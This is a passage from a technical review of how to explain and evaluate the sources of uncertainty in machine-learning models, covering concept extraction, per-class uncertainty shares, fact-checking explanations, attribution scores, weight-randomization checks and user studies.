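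When the aim is to explain uncertainty, the search looks for an input with low uncertainty, so low uncertainty cannot also prove that the input it finds is realistic. The attacks of Ledda and colleagues removed almost all of an ensemble's disagreement without making the images any more realistic. Adversarial training only partly protects against such changes, so a robust model can only partly replace the generator. If someone has to retrain a model to make it robust, the counterfactuals explain the retrained model rather than the original.

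### Concepts linked to uncertainty

Counterfactuals and heat maps usually explain one input at a time. *Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (Roberts, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) looks for patterns across a whole dataset by extracting recurring visual concepts, such as a type of fur, and measuring how each affects uncertainty.

They split images into a certain and an uncertain group by fitting two bell curves to the uncertainty estimates. They then cut the images into patches, passed them through a pretrained network, and applied non-negative matrix factorisation to the activations of each group. This expresses each patch's activations as a sum of a few shared patterns, with no negative amounts. For example, if two patterns are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 0), a patch with activations (2, 3, 2) contains twice the first and once the second. Each pattern is a concept, and a person can work out what it represents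 from the patches that contain the most of it.

The researchers varied the amounts of the concepts in an image, which changed the image's probability of belonging to the uncertain group. They measured a concept's importance as the share of that variation it caused, alone or in combination with other concepts. In one example, a classifier labelled a white wolf as a Samoyed, a white breed of dog. The label came from the concepts of a Samoyed's ears, face and legs, while the uncertainty came from the concepts of a wolf's head, fur and legs.

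Roberts and colleagues used the concepts to decide which predictions to reject. Each of 20 runs used 1,000 images, 40% of which were unlike the classifier's training classes. One method first rejected the images whose strongest concept was linked to uncertainty, in order of uncertainty. This gave significantly better accuracy across rejection rates than using entropy alone, and once about 20% of images had been rejected, it also removed more of the unfamiliar ones. Using only the concepts worked better than entropy at medium rejection rates but worse at high ones.

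A second experiment tried to separate photographs of new kinds of objects, which are useful for retraining, from noisy or blurred ones, which are not. Averaged over six types of distortion, the score was 79.9 out of 100 for total entropy, 78.5 for epistemic uncertainty and 88.4 for the amount of the noise concepts in each image. The comparison favours the concepts, because the researchers trained a small classifier to recognise noisy patches, in place of a person inspecting the concepts, and the other two measures had no such help. Ranking images by how important the noise concepts were to their uncertainty scored 86.1, lower than ranking them by the amount of those concepts, so much of the benefit seems to come from describing the images well rather than from explaining the uncertainty.

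They also applied the method to a language model that predicts people's occupations from short biographies. Among uncertain predictions of "physician", the most important concept covered female pronouns and words such as "co-founder", and its correlation with gender was 0.3. Removing it changed the predictions for many professors and chiropractors wrongly labelled physicians, and improved a standard measure of gender bias by 0.0027. Correcting every such error would have improved it by 0.0069. Removing a concept gives stronger evidence than highlighting it, but this concept contained more than gender, so the improvement may have had other causes.

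The concepts come from fixed-size patches, and Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that these concepts may miss pixel-level detail. The method is therefore unlikely to identify an attack that spreads tiny changes over a whole image.

### Dividing epistemic uncertainty among classes

A doctor may care less about which pixels cause uncertainty than about whether it involves a dangerous disease. Toure and Stephens divide epistemic uncertainty among the classes with the formula

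C_k = Var(p_k) / (2μ_k),

where p_k is the probability of class k, and μ_k and Var(p_k) are its mean and variance across networks or dropout passes.

The formula comes from approximating mutual information. The curvature of entropy with respect to p_k is −1/p_k, so variation in p_k lowers the expected entropy, and raises mutual information, by about Var(p_k)/(2μ_k). This approximation has no terms that mix classes, so the C_k add up to roughly the mutual information.

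Suppose two networks grade a photograph of a retina.

| Class | Network 1 | Network 2 | Mean | Variance | C_k (nats) | Exact share (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild disease | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.0036 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Severe disease | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.0036 | 0.018 | 0.019 |

Mild and severe disease have the same variance, but severe disease gets twice the uncertainty because its mean probability is half as large. The score is designed this way because the variance of a rare class is always small, so a score based on variance alone would understate its uncertainty.

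The last column shows mutual information divided exactly among the classes. Toure and Stephens prefer the approximation because the exact share of a very rare class is always close to zero. But for such classes the approximation may no longer measure mutual information. If one network in 100 gives severe disease a probability of 1 and the others give it 0, C_k is 0.495 nats, while the exact share is only 0.046. The researchers' check, based on how lopsided the probabilities are, would flag this case. In their retina experiment, more than 94% of the estimates for the two milder grades passed the check, compared with only 63% for the most severe grade.

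That experiment used 39,970 photographs in four grades, two of which require treatment. The system referred the photographs with the highest C_k for either of those two grades. Some accepted patients needed treatment but were graded by the model as not needing it. Their share of all accepted patients who needed treatment, averaged over all thresholds, was 0.285 with C_k, 0.436 with mutual information, and 0.452 with a version of mutual information for the two serious grades alone. Knowing which grades matter therefore does not explain the improvement. With 80% of photographs accepted, the difference was smaller, at 30.2% with C_k and 33.9% with mutual information.

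The advantage depended on how the researchers produced the varying predictions. With Monte Carlo dropout, the average was 0.419 for C_k and 0.425 for mutual information. Another of their scores, which also requires the probabilities of a safe and a serious grade to move in opposite directions, reached 0.197.

Dividing the uncertainty among classes can also distinguish errors with similar total uncertainty. When the model classified the most severe grade as a healthy eye, the second most severe grade had the largest share of the uncertainty. When the model predicted one grade too low, the share for a healthy eye was higher. These shares show which diagnoses contribute to the uncertainty, but not what in the photograph causes it.

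### Explaining uncertainty in words

Language models can add phrases such as "I'm not sure" to their answers, but these phrases give no reason for the uncertainty and often do not match it. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), standard models scored close to 0.5 for faithfulness, the worst-case baseline, and asking them to express uncertainty helped only modestly.

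Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, had models explain their uncertainty by pointing to conflicts between sources. Their system, CLUE, is unrelated to the earlier method of the same name. It gives a model a claim and two pieces of evidence, and calculates the entropy over three verdicts: supported, refuted or neutral. It then uses the model's attention, the weights linking words to one another, to find pairs of phrases that matter for the verdict. A second model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The first model receives the three most important pairs and writes a verdict and an explanation of its uncertainty. Another version also steers the model's attention towards those phrases as it writes.

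One way to test faithfulness is to insert a random adjective or adverb into the input and measure how much the entropy changes. A faithful explanation should mention the inserted word more often when it has a large effect on the entropy. The correlation between the size of the effect and how often explanations mention the word was calculated for three models and two datasets.

| Method | Range of correlations |
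|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | −0.130 to −0.028 |
| Phrase pairs in the prompt | 0.005 to 0.089 |
| Phrase pairs and attention steering | 0.020 to 0.102 |

Ordinary prompting did worse than chance, so the improvement is real, but even the highest correlation accounts for only about 1% of the variation. The test also measures whether explanations mention words that someone added, not whether the conflict an explanation describes caused the uncertainty. Removing one of the conflicting passages and remeasuring the entropy would test that causal link more directly.

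Twelve people also ranked three explanations for each claim, one from ordinary prompting and one from each version of the system. Sun and colleagues report that people ranked their system's explanations first for helpfulness 73% of the time and for overall quality 68% of the time. These figures appear to combine the two versions, because adding the figures for ordinary prompting brings the totals to about 100%. Random ranking would put one of the two versions first 67% of the time, so people seem to have slightly preferred the system for helpfulness and hardly at all for overall quality.

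The system explains uncertainty only through agreements and conflicts within the evidence. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty can also come from missing evidence or gaps in the model's knowledge. In those cases the model still receives three pairs of phrases and an instruction to explain how they affect its confidence, so it may give a plausible but incorrect reason for its uncertainty.

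## What an explanation of uncertainty would have to show

Heat maps, counterfactuals and written explanations of uncertainty can be plausible but wrong. To check an explanation, someone has to change the input, the model or the training data and measure the uncertainty again.

| Requirement | Test | Published for explanations of uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the named cause changes the uncertainty as stated | Remove or alter the credited features and rerun the model | Yes |
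| The explanation finds a cause that the experimenter planted | Add noise tied to chosen features, or withhold training data | Yes |
| It stays stable while the input and the uncertainty barely change | Compare explanations of slightly different inputs | Yes |
| When a small change moves the uncertainty, it identifies what made the difference | Undo parts of the change and rerun the model | Apparently not |
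| It changes when the model's weights are random | Replace the weights and explain the same input again | Only for related kinds of explanation |
| Acting on it reduces the uncertainty | Collect the missing data and retrain | Partly |

The requirement about small changes is an inference from the attacks on confidence. Applying the random-weight test to explanations of uncertainty is also an inference. All six requirements concern whether an explanation describes the estimate correctly, not whether the cause it names is a valid reason for uncertainty.

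### Removing a cause and planting one

The most common test is to blur or replace the features to which the explanation attributes the most uncertainty, then measure how far the uncertainty falls. But replacing a feature can make the input unlike anything in the training data, which raises uncertainty for a different reason. A rise is therefore hard to interpret, but a large fall is good evidence for the explanation because it occurs despite any such effect.

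*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* avoids this problem by retraining the model after removing features. Its method assigns each feature credit for the uncertainty by multiplying the feature's reconstruction error by its importance for the prediction. On colorectal cancer data, removing the features with the most credit generally left the retrained model with a higher AUROC than removing those with the largest reconstruction errors. The paper concludes that its credits match the true uncertainty better. However, removing features unrelated to cancer would also leave the AUROC high, and the test does not measure the uncertainty itself.

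An experimenter who builds the cause of uncertainty into the data knows the correct explanation. Iversen and colleagues simulated data in which 5 of 75 features determined the noise. They averaged the credit each method gave each feature over 200 inputs, then measured what share of the noise features ranked in the top five.

| Method | Most uncertain inputs | Random inputs | Least uncertain inputs |
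|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of the predicted variance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Watson and colleagues' Shapley values | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| CLUE (the counterfactual method) | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Picking features at random would give 0.07. CLUE searches for a more certain input, so it has little to find when the prediction is already fairly certain. Watson and colleagues' method explained a different type of model, which may account for part of its lower score.

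A method can also miss a planted cause because the model never learned it. If the model's estimate doesn't respond to a feature, a correct explanation of it won't include that feature. Iversen and colleagues therefore first checked that their models' uncertainty predicted the errors.

### Eight scores for uncertainty attributions

Most papers evaluate their method in their own way, which makes the results hard to compare. In March 2026, Schiller and colleagues proposed a common set of five properties and eight scores. They adapted four properties from an existing list for explanations of predictions and added a fifth, conveyance.

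- **Correctness:** feature flipping replaces features in order of credit and tracks the uncertainty.
- **Consistency:** repeatability compares attributions of the same input from different random seeds, once by cosine similarity and once by rank correlation.
- **Continuity:** relative input stability compares the change in an attribution with the change in the input.
- **Compactness:** complexity is the entropy of the credits, which is highest when all features get the same credit.
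- **Conveyance:** relative rank improvement measures whether a feature gains credit after a disturbance. Uncertainty conveyance similarity compares the attribution with a theoretical prediction, again by cosine and by rank.

They applied the scores to the diagonal of Bley and colleagues' covariance matrix. The differing versions of the network came from Monte Carlo dropout or from dropconnect, which switches off individual weights instead of whole units. The two tasks were predicting wine quality from 11 measurements and classifying the handwritten digits in MNIST. For each task, they trained small networks on five splits of the data and explained 100 test inputs per split.

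The table gives the wine results with dropout. The fourth column covers layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), integrated gradients, and a method that multiplies each input value by its slope. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's predictions near the input.

| Property | Score | Better if | LRP and gradient methods | Shapley sampling | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Feature flipping | lower | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
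| Consistency | Repeatability (cosine) | higher | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Consistency | Repeatability (rank) | higher | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Continuity | Relative input stability | lower | 24 to 26 | 4.5 | 510 |
| Compactness | Complexity | lower | 1.70 to 1.72 | 2.38 | 2.36 |
| Conveyance | Relative rank improvement | higher | 0.72 | −0.50 | −2.01 |
| Conveyance | Conveyance similarity (cosine) | higher | 0.71 to 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
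| Conveyance | Conveyance similarity (rank) | higher | 0.69 to 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Shapley sampling and LIME served as a check on the scores. Both methods sample randomly, which makes them unsuitable for Bley and colleagues' method, so a useful score should penalise them, as most of the scores did.

Complexity helps explain some of the other results. Equal credit for all 11 features would give a complexity of ln 11, or 2.40, and both sampling methods scored close to that, so their attributions were almost flat. Two nearly flat attributions always have a high cosine similarity, even if they rank the features completely differently. This is why Shapley sampling scored 0.96 on one version of repeatability and 0.01 on the other. Flatness may also have helped Shapley sampling get the best stability score, although LIME's attributions were nearly as flat and got the worst. Schiller and colleagues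 found that a few extreme cases dominated the average stability score, and they advise against relying on it.

The attribution methods scored almost the same on feature flipping. Schiller and colleagues' discussion implies that this score is relative to the original uncertainty. If so, 1.12 means that removing the features supposed to cause the uncertainty raised it on average. The score was about 0.90 with dropconnect, and on the digits it was about 0.75 with dropout and 0.50 with dropconnect. Removing features in random order would show how much of the fall in uncertainty was due to the attributions, but the experiments did not include this comparison.

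### What the conveyance scores mean

To measure relative rank improvement on the wine data, the researchers moved one feature at a time to four standard deviations above its average. They then computed

(rank before − rank after) / rank before,

where rank 1 is the feature with the most credit. A feature that rises from eighth to second place scores 0.75.

An average of 0.72 is close to the maximum possible, 0.73. Each of the 11 features is shifted in turn, so each starting rank occurs once. If the shifted feature always moved to first place, the average would be 1 − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/11)/11, or 0.73. Moving it to a random rank would give −0.65 on average, and moving it to last place every time would give −2.02.

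LRP and the gradient methods gave the shifted feature the most credit almost every time. Shapley sampling did only slightly better than chance. LIME nearly always put the shifted feature last, which random sampling alone can't explain. The test is fairly easy, though, because a shift of four standard deviations is large. In a nearly linear network, a feature's credit is its slope times its value, so an extreme value makes the credits vary more between versions of the network.

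On the digits, the researchers inverted the colours of small patches, and the average score was negative for every method, from −0.14 to −0.44. The average can be negative even if most patches gained credit, because falling from first to tenth place scores −9 while rising from tenth to first scores only 0.9. Inverting a patch also may not make the network more uncertain, for example if the patch is in an empty corner. Schiller and colleagues leave open whether the attributions or the test were at fault. Measuring the uncertainty before and after each inversion, and keeping only the inversions that raised it, would help to settle this.

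Conveyance similarity measures something else. It approximates how much each feature's credit should vary when dropout switches units off:

predicted credit of feature i = p(1 − p) × Σⱼ (∂eᵢ/∂aⱼ)² × aⱼ²,

where p is the dropout probability, aⱼ is the activation of unit j, and eᵢ is feature i's credit for the prediction. A high similarity shows that the randomness reaches the credits as this linear approximation predicts. It doesn't show that the feature caused the uncertainty. With dropconnect, the similarity was close to 1 for most of the non-sampling methods, probably because the researchers applied it only to the last layer, where the approximation should be very accurate.

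For any one attribution method, the two kinds of conveyance score were almost uncorrelated across inputs, with correlations between about −0.11 and 0.09 on the wine data. Schiller and colleagues conclude that the scores capture different aspects of conveyance. That is plausible given how the scores work, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. For the gradient methods on the wine data, rank improvement was so close to its maximum that it had little room to vary. On the digits, its ranking of the methods changed so much from one image to the next that much of the score may be noise.

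### Replacing the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced the random-weights test for explanations of predictions. For a linear function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, an explanation based on slopes is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new explanation. An explanation that stays the same can't describe what the model learned. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, researchers now randomise all the weights at once, a single layer, or successive layers starting from the top or bottom.

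The two-member ensemble shows how the test would work for uncertainty. At (2, 0.5), with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), feature 2 gets all the credit for the variance. Changing the second member's weights to (−1, 1) makes the outputs 2.5 and −1.5 and the variance 4. The members now give feature 1 credits of 2 and −2, but both give feature 2 a credit of 0.5, so feature 1 should get all the credit for the variance.

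The test can also expose a problem with the uncertainty estimate. The plain reconstruction error in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* doesn't depend on the layers that turn the network's features into a diagnosis. Randomising those layers would ruin the diagnoses but change neither the uncertainty nor its explanation. The weighted error would change, because its weights depend on the diagnosis.

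Passing a weight-randomization test is weak evidence that an explanation is right. A map of the ensemble's average prediction would also change with the new weights, although it doesn't explain the variance. Failing isn't conclusive either. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method that does respond to the weights can still fail because of the task, or because the researchers discarded the sign of the credits.

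*Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) also uses random weights, but to test how uncertain an explanation is. That uncertainty should rise as more layers are randomized. An explanation of the model's uncertainty, by contrast, only has to change to match the randomized model.

### Acting on the explanation

Fan (2025), in *Position Paper*, argues that doctors need to know what causes a model's uncertainty, for example too little data on some patients or a flaw in the image. These causes call for different actions, and each action provides a test of the explanation.

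*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* describes a man whom a model wrongly predicted to have lung cancer. More than half of the uncertainty came from the feature "smoker", which could only be yes or no. An oncologist said doctors would need to know how much he smoked. Recording how much every patient smoked and retraining the model would show whether the missing detail had caused the uncertainty.

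*SEVI* (2026), a method for reinforcement learning on real hardware, shows how to test whether missing data causes epistemic uncertainty. The researchers trained uncertainty models on 20, 100 and 200 recorded failures from the same region of situations. On 50 other recordings from that region, uncertainty fell steadily as the training data grew. Because the researchers chose the region, the experiment supports the uncertainty estimate but doesn't test an explanation. To test one, they could train one copy of the model with the data that is missing according to the explanation, and a second copy with the same amount of other data. A larger drop in uncertainty in the first copy would support the explanation.

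### Explanations that miss a small change

Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, notes that a small input change can greatly alter an explanation without altering the prediction. Stability tests check for this failure. An explanation can also fail in the opposite way, by staying the same when the uncertainty changes.

To compute their stability score, Schiller and colleagues generate 50 slightly altered versions of each input and keep only those whose variance differs from the original's by less than 0.05. In the two-member ensemble, moving from (2, 0.5) to (2, 0) lowers the variance from 0.25 to 0, so the score would exclude this change. That makes sense in a test of stability, because an explanation should change when the uncertainty does, but none of the other scores tests whether it changes in the right way. Iversen and colleagues' stability measure doesn't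 filter out such changes, so it penalises an explanation for changing even when the uncertainty has changed too.

Obadinma and colleagues found an example of the opposite failure in their 2024 study of calibration attacks. They took photographs on which an attack had changed the model's confidence by at least 10% and applied Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heat map of the regions that contributed to a class. In the six examples they show, three with lowered and three with raised confidence, the maps hardly changed. They conclude that such maps may not help to identify an attack. Six examples are too few to show how often this happens, and they didn't measure the differences between the maps.

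The result is not surprising, because a map of the prediction needn't show what causes uncertainty. Suppose the logits of two classes are 5 and 2, and an attack raises the second to 4. Confidence in the first class falls from 0.953 to 0.731, but a map of that class's logit can stay the same because only the other logit changed. The same can happen in the two-member ensemble. When its input moves from (2, 0.5) to (2, 0), the average credits stay at 2 and 0, although the variance falls to zero.

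### A test for small changes

The following test would fill the gap:

1. Find a small change that moves the uncertainty but keeps the label.
2. Use the explanation method to divide the difference in uncertainty among the features. For a method that explains one input at a time, subtract the original input's credits from the altered input's.
3. Restore some of the features to their original values and measure the uncertainty again. Repeat this for many groups of features.
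4. Compare the measured effects with the predicted ones, and with the effects of restoring random groups of the same size.
5. Repeat the test with equally large changes that don't move the uncertainty. Restoring the credited features should then have no effect.

Every partly restored input lies between the original and the altered one, so no feature moves further than it did in the attack. This largely avoids the strange inputs that removing features can create.

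In the two-member ensemble, suppose the input changes from (2, 0.5) to (1.5, 0). Both features fall by 0.5, and the variance falls from 0.25 to 0. Restoring feature 1 gives (2, 0), where the variance is still 0. Restoring feature 2 gives (1.5, 0.5), where the variance is 0.25 again. Feature 2 therefore caused the whole difference.

| Explanation of the difference | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
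| Correct answer | 0 | −0.25 |
| Variance of the members' credits | 0 | −0.25 |
| Integrated gradients from the original to the altered input | 0 | −0.25 |
| Slope of the variance at the original, times the change | 0 | −0.50 |
| Variance divided according to the members' average heat map | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Credits for the average prediction | −0.50 | 0 |

The slope identifies the right feature but overstates its effect. In the average heat map, most of the credit goes to the wrong feature, as does all of the credit for the average prediction. The last row is in units of the prediction, not the variance, but it still points to the wrong cause.

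The test must compare the altered input with the original. At (1.5, 0) no variance is left to divide, so a method that explains only the altered input gives both features zero credit. Someone who never saw the original would have no sign that an attack had removed the uncertainty. The test can therefore evaluate explanations in the laboratory but cannot detect attacks.

Changes spread over many pixels are harder to explain. In the earlier example with 10,000 pixels, an attack raised the variance between two members from 0 to 1. Restoring a random half of the pixels halves the difference between the members, so the measured variance falls by 0.75, to 0.25. The full matrix of variances and covariances predicts this fall exactly. Summing each row of the matrix gives each pixel a credit of 0.0001, which predicts a fall of only 0.50 for half the pixels. The diagonal alone predicts a fall of 0.00005.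 An explanation can therefore divide the total correctly and still be wrong about the effect of undoing part of the change.

Nobody seems to have published such a test by late 2026. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) comes fairly close. It manipulated confidence-related phrases in language models' reasoning and measured how the models' confidence changed. It also checked whether changes in the length of the reasoning could explain the effect, and found no consistent link between length and confidence. That check is a good way to rule out a rival cause. However, the researchers chose the phrases based on their own hypothesis, not the output of an explanation method.

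### Whether explanations of uncertainty help people

People may find an explanation helpful even if it is wrong. Sun and colleagues asked participants to judge explanations of a fact-checking model's uncertainty by their helpfulness, coverage, non-redundancy and consistency. None of these criteria measures whether an explanation identified what had made the model uncertain, and the participants had no way to check this.

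*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested Sun and colleagues' method on 208 crowdworkers. Each person saw eight claims, each with an AI system's verdict, its certainty and two documents they could open. For each claim, they chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also got explanations of the system's uncertainty, another got explanations of its verdict, and a third got neither. The researchers lightly edited some explanations that hadn't followed the instructions.

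They expected explanations of uncertainty to be more useful than explanations of the verdict and to reduce reliance on wrong advice. But participants in every group found the documents most useful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis covering the same experiment, reports no effect on people's confidence in their decisions. When the system was wrong, confidence averaged 5.76 out of 7 with explanations of uncertainty, 5.59 with explanations of the verdict and 5.70 with neither.

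*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* reports a more encouraging but much smaller study. Five medical experts each judged nine classifications of blood cells, first with an uncertainty score and then with a map of the uncertainty's causes. With only the score, they agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 judgments where it was wrong. The map tended to raise their confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong predictions that had high uncertainty.

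Results were mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty, where a warning matters most. In 4 of 15 responses, the map increased the expert's confidence in the wrong answer. The experts said the map matched their reasons for being unsure. An explanation can therefore make a wrong prediction more convincing by matching what an expert already thinks.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) varied whether people saw a language model's uncertainty about its whole answer, each token, or the relations in its reasoning. People's confidence in their own answers averaged 4.25 out of 5 when they saw no uncertainty information and 3.96 when they saw uncertainty about relations. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the drop in confidence is an improvement only if it is mainly in people's confidence in wrong answers.

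In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who plan hospital shifts tried a system that forecasts staff absences. Nine wanted explanations with the forecasts, and one wondered why the system could predict absences on some days but not on others. Another asked what to do with the uncertainty. A third said that high uncertainty would be a reason to schedule extra staff, a decision that doesn't require knowing what caused the uncertainty.

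None of these studies seems to have compared a correct explanation with a plausible but false one. A control group could see an explanation from another case, or one from a model with random weights. If these improved people's decisions as much as correct explanations did, the benefit would come from having an explanation rather than from its content.
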